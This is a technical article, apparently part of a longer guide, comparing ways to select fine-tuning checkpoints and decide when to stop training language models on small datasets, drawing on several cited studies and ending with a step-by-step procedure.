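In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) trained a model on only 3,542 demonstrations in wireless engineering and general maths. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.68 and then rose slightly to 0.71. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than starting from an earlier one, although Sun gives no figures for the difference. The role of repetition is unclear here too. The listed settings specify a single epoch, but the training loss ended at 0.36, about half the validation loss, which would be unusual if the model had seen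 each example only once.

Stopping too early can also hurt. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four SFT checkpoints of a model that had to combine several reasoning skills. Results were poor when training started from the earliest checkpoint, much better from the one at about 2,000 steps, and best from the one at about 3,000. The model apparently had to learn the basic skills from demonstrations before reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them.

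## Comparing the rules for when to stop

A developer can choose a checkpoint in at least seven ways. Each needs different data and goes wrong in a different way.

| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | Held-out demonstrations | Picks too early a checkpoint when later ones are overconfident but write better answers |
| Highest reward-model score | A reward model and generated answers | Inherits the reward model's errors, and most small projects don't have one |
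| Highest judged win rate | Fresh prompts, an LLM judge and answers to compare against | Favours length and formatting, and is noisy with few prompts |
| Highest checked accuracy | Questions with known answers | Covers only tasks that a program can check, and is noisy with few questions |
| Most agreement among checkpoints | Questions without known answers | Favours mistakes that most checkpoints share |
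| Training-token accuracy near 100% | Only the training data | Can't distinguish between runs that have all reached 100% |
| Fixed number of epochs, keeping the last checkpoint | No held-out data | Depends entirely on choosing a good number of epochs |

Chang and colleagues tested the agreement rule. Every checkpoint from a run answers the same questions, and the developer keeps the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer. If five checkpoints answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the three that answered 12 each get a point. This works when checkpoints agree on correct answers more often than on wrong ones. The rule penalises a late checkpoint that solves a problem all the earlier ones got wrong in the same way. The answers also have to be short enough for software to match, so the rule doesn't suit essays or chat.

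### Sixty runs and three selection rules

Chang and colleagues compared agreement, checked accuracy and validation loss on 60 completed maths runs. The runs covered 19 configurations of model, test and fine-tuning method, most of them run with three different random seeds. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Each run saved a checkpoint every 25 updates and another at the end, which gave 10 to 31 checkpoints to choose from.

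The team applied each rule to the same validation questions, starting with 32 and increasing to the full set of 305 to 313. It repeated this with 200 random orderings of the questions and averaged the results. It then measured the chosen checkpoints' accuracy on separate test questions, using greedy decoding. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the chosen checkpoints and the last checkpoint of the same run.

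| Rule | Difference from last checkpoint, 32 questions | Difference from last checkpoint, all questions | 95% interval, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Validation loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

With all the questions, checked accuracy beat validation loss by 0.71 points and agreement beat it by 0.85, with both 95% intervals above zero. But neither rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation. The intervals for that comparison suggest that any average gain from choosing a checkpoint is below half a point, though they are not proof that the rules are equally good. Checked accuracy did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and worse in 10.

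With more validation data, the checkpoints chosen by checked accuracy and by agreement each improved by about 0.3 points, while those chosen by validation loss improved by only 0.05. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the loss rule's disadvantage. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the loss, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss is still often the wrong choice.

However, the disadvantage of 0.70 points is small, about nine questions on a test of 1,319. The median disadvantage in the HotpotQA runs was larger, at 3.9 points, but those models answered at temperature 1, where sharpening helps, and the figure was measured against the best of several noisy scores.

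Chang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, and fixed the method before training began. With 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions, the checkpoints chosen by checked accuracy scored 1.05 points higher than those chosen by loss, and those chosen by agreement scored 1.08 points higher. They scored only 0.09 and 0.12 points higher than the last checkpoint, and the intervals for both of these smaller differences again included zero. This is a stronger test than the maths comparison, which the team designed after the runs were complete, but it covers only four configurations.

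A third comparison is less favourable to the alternatives. The original maths validation sets contained several rewordings of the same questions, so the team built a set of 1,024 distinct questions and applied it to 12 existing runs. Stopping on checked accuracy scored 0.45 points higher than stopping on loss (interval −0.10 to +1.00). In these runs, the lowest-loss checkpoints were on average only 0.10 points worse than the last ones.

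None of these comparisons shows how long to train. The last checkpoint did well in runs of 249 to 756 updates, lengths the researchers had chosen. It might have been much worse after ten times as many updates. The tests also measured only accuracy, so they would not have detected a loss of variety or of general instruction-following.

### Why the best score is usually too high

The checkpoints in a run do differ. Across 75 runs, including most of those above, the median gap between the best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points. But part of any such gap is due to chance, and choosing the highest score favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

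Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half at random, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and tested it on the other. On the half used for choosing, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points. On the other half, its lead was 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing and measuring on the same questions.

The problem is worse with the small prompt sets that developers often use for judging written answers. If a checkpoint's true win rate is $p$ and a judge compares its answers on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the measured win rate is

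$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 prompts and a true win rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured win rate is $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or 7.1 percentage points. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and a developer tests each on its own 50 prompts. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured win rate will be about 11 points too high. The table gives this inflation for other numbers of prompts and checkpoints.

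| Prompts per checkpoint | Standard error | Inflation, best of 3 | Inflation, best of 10 | Inflation, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Developers usually test every checkpoint on the same prompts, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect the choice. If the errors in any two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten checkpoints on 50 prompts scores about 7.7 points too high, compared with 10.9 if the errors were independent.

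Testing checkpoints on the same prompts also makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose two checkpoints each win about half of 500 comparisons, but get different verdicts on 20% of the prompts. The difference between their win rates then has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.2 points if each were tested on a separate set of 500 prompts.

An inflated winning score does no harm when the checkpoints are equally good, provided that the developer doesn't report it as the model's true quality. The problem is more serious when one checkpoint is better and noise hides the difference. If the true difference is 3 points and each checkpoint is scored on a separate set of 50 prompts, a developer would pick the worse of the two about 38% of the time. A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint, but it can't correct a bad choice.

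### Letting a judge end the run

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used an LLM judge for early stopping. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a small set of demonstrations, then trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers that it had written and graded itself. They saved a checkpoint every 200 updates, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint.

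Stopping by win rate needs no reference answers, and it measures what the model writes. But with 253 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 points, and neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than that. If a developer stops as soon as a new checkpoint wins fewer than half of its comparisons, and each checkpoint would truly beat the one before it 52% of the time, every check has about a 26% chance of stopping the run by mistake. Over five checks, treated as independent, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is about 78%. Prechelt's slower rules dealt with the same problem in loss curves by waiting for stronger evidence that the model was getting worse.

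*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a variant with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It averages two win rates, one against the previous checkpoint on 253 ordinary prompts and one against fixed answers on versions of those prompts with a word limit. Training stops when the average falls. A fall in the first win rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers got worse. If a checkpoint beats its predecessor 60% of the time and the next beats it 55% of the time, both are improvements. Comparing every checkpoint with the same fixed answers avoids this ambiguity.

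The same paper shows that length control doesn't fully remove the effect of answer length on a judged win rate. The researchers asked one model for answers of various lengths, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. Many neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than six points, so a change in answer length during training could change which checkpoint looks best, even with the correction.

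### Choosing a checkpoint versus ending a run

Early stopping uses one signal to decide both when training ends and which checkpoint to keep. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, separated these decisions in experiments on classifiers. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a 50-layer network on two image datasets. They compared completing the run and then choosing a checkpoint with stopping once the signal had gone 20 epochs without improving.

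They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell short of the best score in the run, as a percentage of that best score. The table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall for networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss that SFT uses. Macro-F1 is a classification score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

| Data and test score | When the signal is used | Shortfall when choosing by cross-entropy | Shortfall when choosing by the test score's validation value |
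|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, macro-F1 | After the full run | 31.2% | 17.1% |
| Tables, macro-F1 | To stop training | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Tables, accuracy | After the full run | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Tables, accuracy | To stop training | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Images, accuracy | After the full run | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Images, accuracy | To stop training | 18.3% | 3.0% |

This work supports loss-based selection only in some conditions, although Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence for that approach. On tabular data, loss was the safer signal for ending a run, while the target score was better for choosing a checkpoint afterwards. On images, accuracy was far better for both purposes.

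Accuracy may be a poor stopping signal on small datasets because it changes in jumps, while loss can register much smaller changes. A tabular dataset with 1,000 examples left about 135 for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. It could easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network was still improving, and the stopping rule did not count a tie as an improvement.

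Apicella and colleagues also tested C-Loss, which, unlike cross-entropy, limits how much a single confident mistake can add to the total. When they used it to choose among the image networks in the table, the shortfall in accuracy was 1.6%, about the same as when they chose by accuracy itself. This fits the explanation that a few confident errors cause much of the mismatch between loss and accuracy. The study included no transformers or language tasks, so it is unknown whether a bounded loss would work as well for written answers.

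Developers with small SFT datasets can often avoid deciding when to stop, because the runs are short. They can complete each planned run and compare the results afterwards. The target score did best when it was used this way.

### How averaging and temperature change the best epoch

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, found that a checkpoint with a worse loss can become the better one after simple adjustments. They studied three:

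- Temperature scaling, described earlier, fits a single temperature and leaves the model's ranking of tokens unchanged.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from all checkpoints up to a given epoch of one run. The result is a single model.
- Ensembling combines the predictions of models from several separate runs, so the developer has to run all of them to produce each token.

On a set of satellite images, the ordinary loss was lowest at epoch 2, at 1.58, and had risen to 2.83 by epoch 50. The classical rule would therefore keep the network from epoch 2. Applying all three adjustments lowered the loss to 1.49 at epoch 2 and to 1.31 at epoch 50, so the later networks had learned something useful that the ordinary loss did not reflect.

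Ranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 8,850 examples from Guanaco, a collection of chat conversations. They trained eight models for six epochs each at a constant learning rate. Between epochs 1 and 2, perplexity and next-token error got worse without adjustments but improved with them. The same reversal happened on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, between epochs 2 and 3.

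The next table compares choosing the epoch before making the adjustments with choosing it afterward. Next-token error is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction differs from the demonstration.

| Adjustments | When the epoch was chosen | Perplexity | Next-token error | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.76 | 32.8% | 46.6% |
| Averaging and temperature | Before adjusting | 3.47 | 30.8% | 46.8% |
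| Averaging and temperature | After adjusting | 3.46 | 29.7% | 47.0% |
| All three, with eight runs | Before adjusting | 3.25 | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| All three, with eight runs | After adjusting | 3.14 | 28.9% | 47.5% |

Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the adjustments. For a single run, choosing the epoch afterwards lowered perplexity by only another 0.01, though it lowered next-token error by 1.1 points. MMLU gains were under one point, and individual runs varied a lot. None of the three measures scores a written answer, so the experiment doesn't show which epoch produced the best chat responses.

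Ranjan and colleagues' work helps explain why validation loss rises. They argue that a network keeps learning general patterns from good training examples while memorising the noise in others. In their experiments, predictions on mislabelled images changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of this unstable learning and keeps the patterns that persist. The best-fitting temperature also rose during training because the network became more overconfident.

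In text, they count having several acceptable next tokens as a kind of noise. A demonstration that begins with "Restart" when "Reboot" would be just as good resembles an image with an arbitrary label. Each model then learns some arbitrary preferences, as Carlsson and colleagues' models did when the order of their training data changed. Ensembling models with different preferences should spread probability across the alternatives and lower the loss.

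Overconfidence can't fully explain the rise in validation loss in the chat experiment. Next-token error fell, and temperature scaling doesn't change that error, so averaging must have changed some of the tokens the model ranked first. The published chat results combine the two methods, so they don't show how much of the rise temperature scaling alone would remove. The averaged model also includes weights from earlier epochs, which may account for part of its advantage over the latest checkpoint.

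Ranjan and colleagues recommend using the adjusted scores to decide when to stop. For a single run this takes little extra work, since the developer only has to keep a running average of the weights and fit one number. It also reduces the random swings between neighbouring checkpoints. However, the result depends on how often checkpoints are saved. In the chat experiment, saving one every 0.7 epochs gave the best MMLU score, while saving one every 0.1 epochs made the best epoch come about two epochs later.

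The fitted temperature helps diagnose a rise in loss, but it may be a poor setting for generating answers, as in the earlier worked example. A developer should choose the generation temperature by looking at the answers it produces.

### A procedure for small datasets

A developer who can do several short runs could use the following procedure. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a problem that at least one of them found.

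1. Before training, set aside validation prompts and a separate final test set. Keep rewordings of the same question, and prompts from the same customer, in the same part. Otherwise, a model that has memorised its training answers will look as if it has improved.

2. Train separate models for several numbers of epochs, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and let the learning rate decay fully in each run so that the comparison is fair. Keep only the last checkpoint of each run, since Chang and colleagues found no clear gain from searching among the others. Having four candidates instead of thirty also leaves less room for luck. These runs add up to 15 epochs, which for a model and dataset like those of s1 would take about 21 GPU-hours.

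3. Compare the models' answers to the same fresh prompts, at the temperature that users will get. Use a program to check correctness where possible. Otherwise, use a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the demonstrations, and compare all the models with the same fixed answers. Show the judge each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie, as Yuan and colleagues did in their final tests. People should also read some of the answers, and the developer should record their length and formatting, because a judge may be rewarding those. A few hundred prompts are enough to find large differences but not differences of one or two points.

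4. Give each model at least one test outside the training task that requires it to write something, such as IFEval, because task scores alone did not reveal the decline in O'Neill and colleagues' models. If the demonstrations contain many facts that are new to the model, test facts it already knew as well.

5. Sample several answers to each prompt and measure how much they vary. For maths or code, the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts is more informative than variety of wording. This step matters most if the developer plans to draw many answers and keep the best, or to continue with reinforcement learning.

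6. Record validation loss for every run, both as it is and after fitting a temperature. If much of the rise remains after fitting, overconfidence is not the main cause, and the developer should look harder for errors and copied text. Loss remains useful for comparing learning rates in one-epoch runs, and as a warning before reinforcement learning. A sudden change can also reveal a fault in the data or the loss mask.

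7. Choose the shortest run whose answers are about as good as the best, unless a longer run is better by clearly more than the sampling error. Longer runs more often reduce variety and general ability, so a difference that could be luck doesn't justify them. If the eight-epoch run is clearly the best and its side effects are acceptable, try a longer one, because the best number of epochs may lie outside the range tested.

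8. Score the chosen model once on the final test set and report that score. If the developer goes back and picks another model because the score is disappointing, the test set has become validation data, and a new one is needed for an unbiased estimate.

With only 50 prompts and no way to check answers automatically, the results of steps 3 to 5 will be too noisy to separate similar models. A developer could instead compare two complete runs, for instance of two and four epochs, and keep the shorter one unless people reading the answers clearly prefer the longer one. Spending the remaining time on writing more validation prompts would probably help more than saving extra checkpoints.
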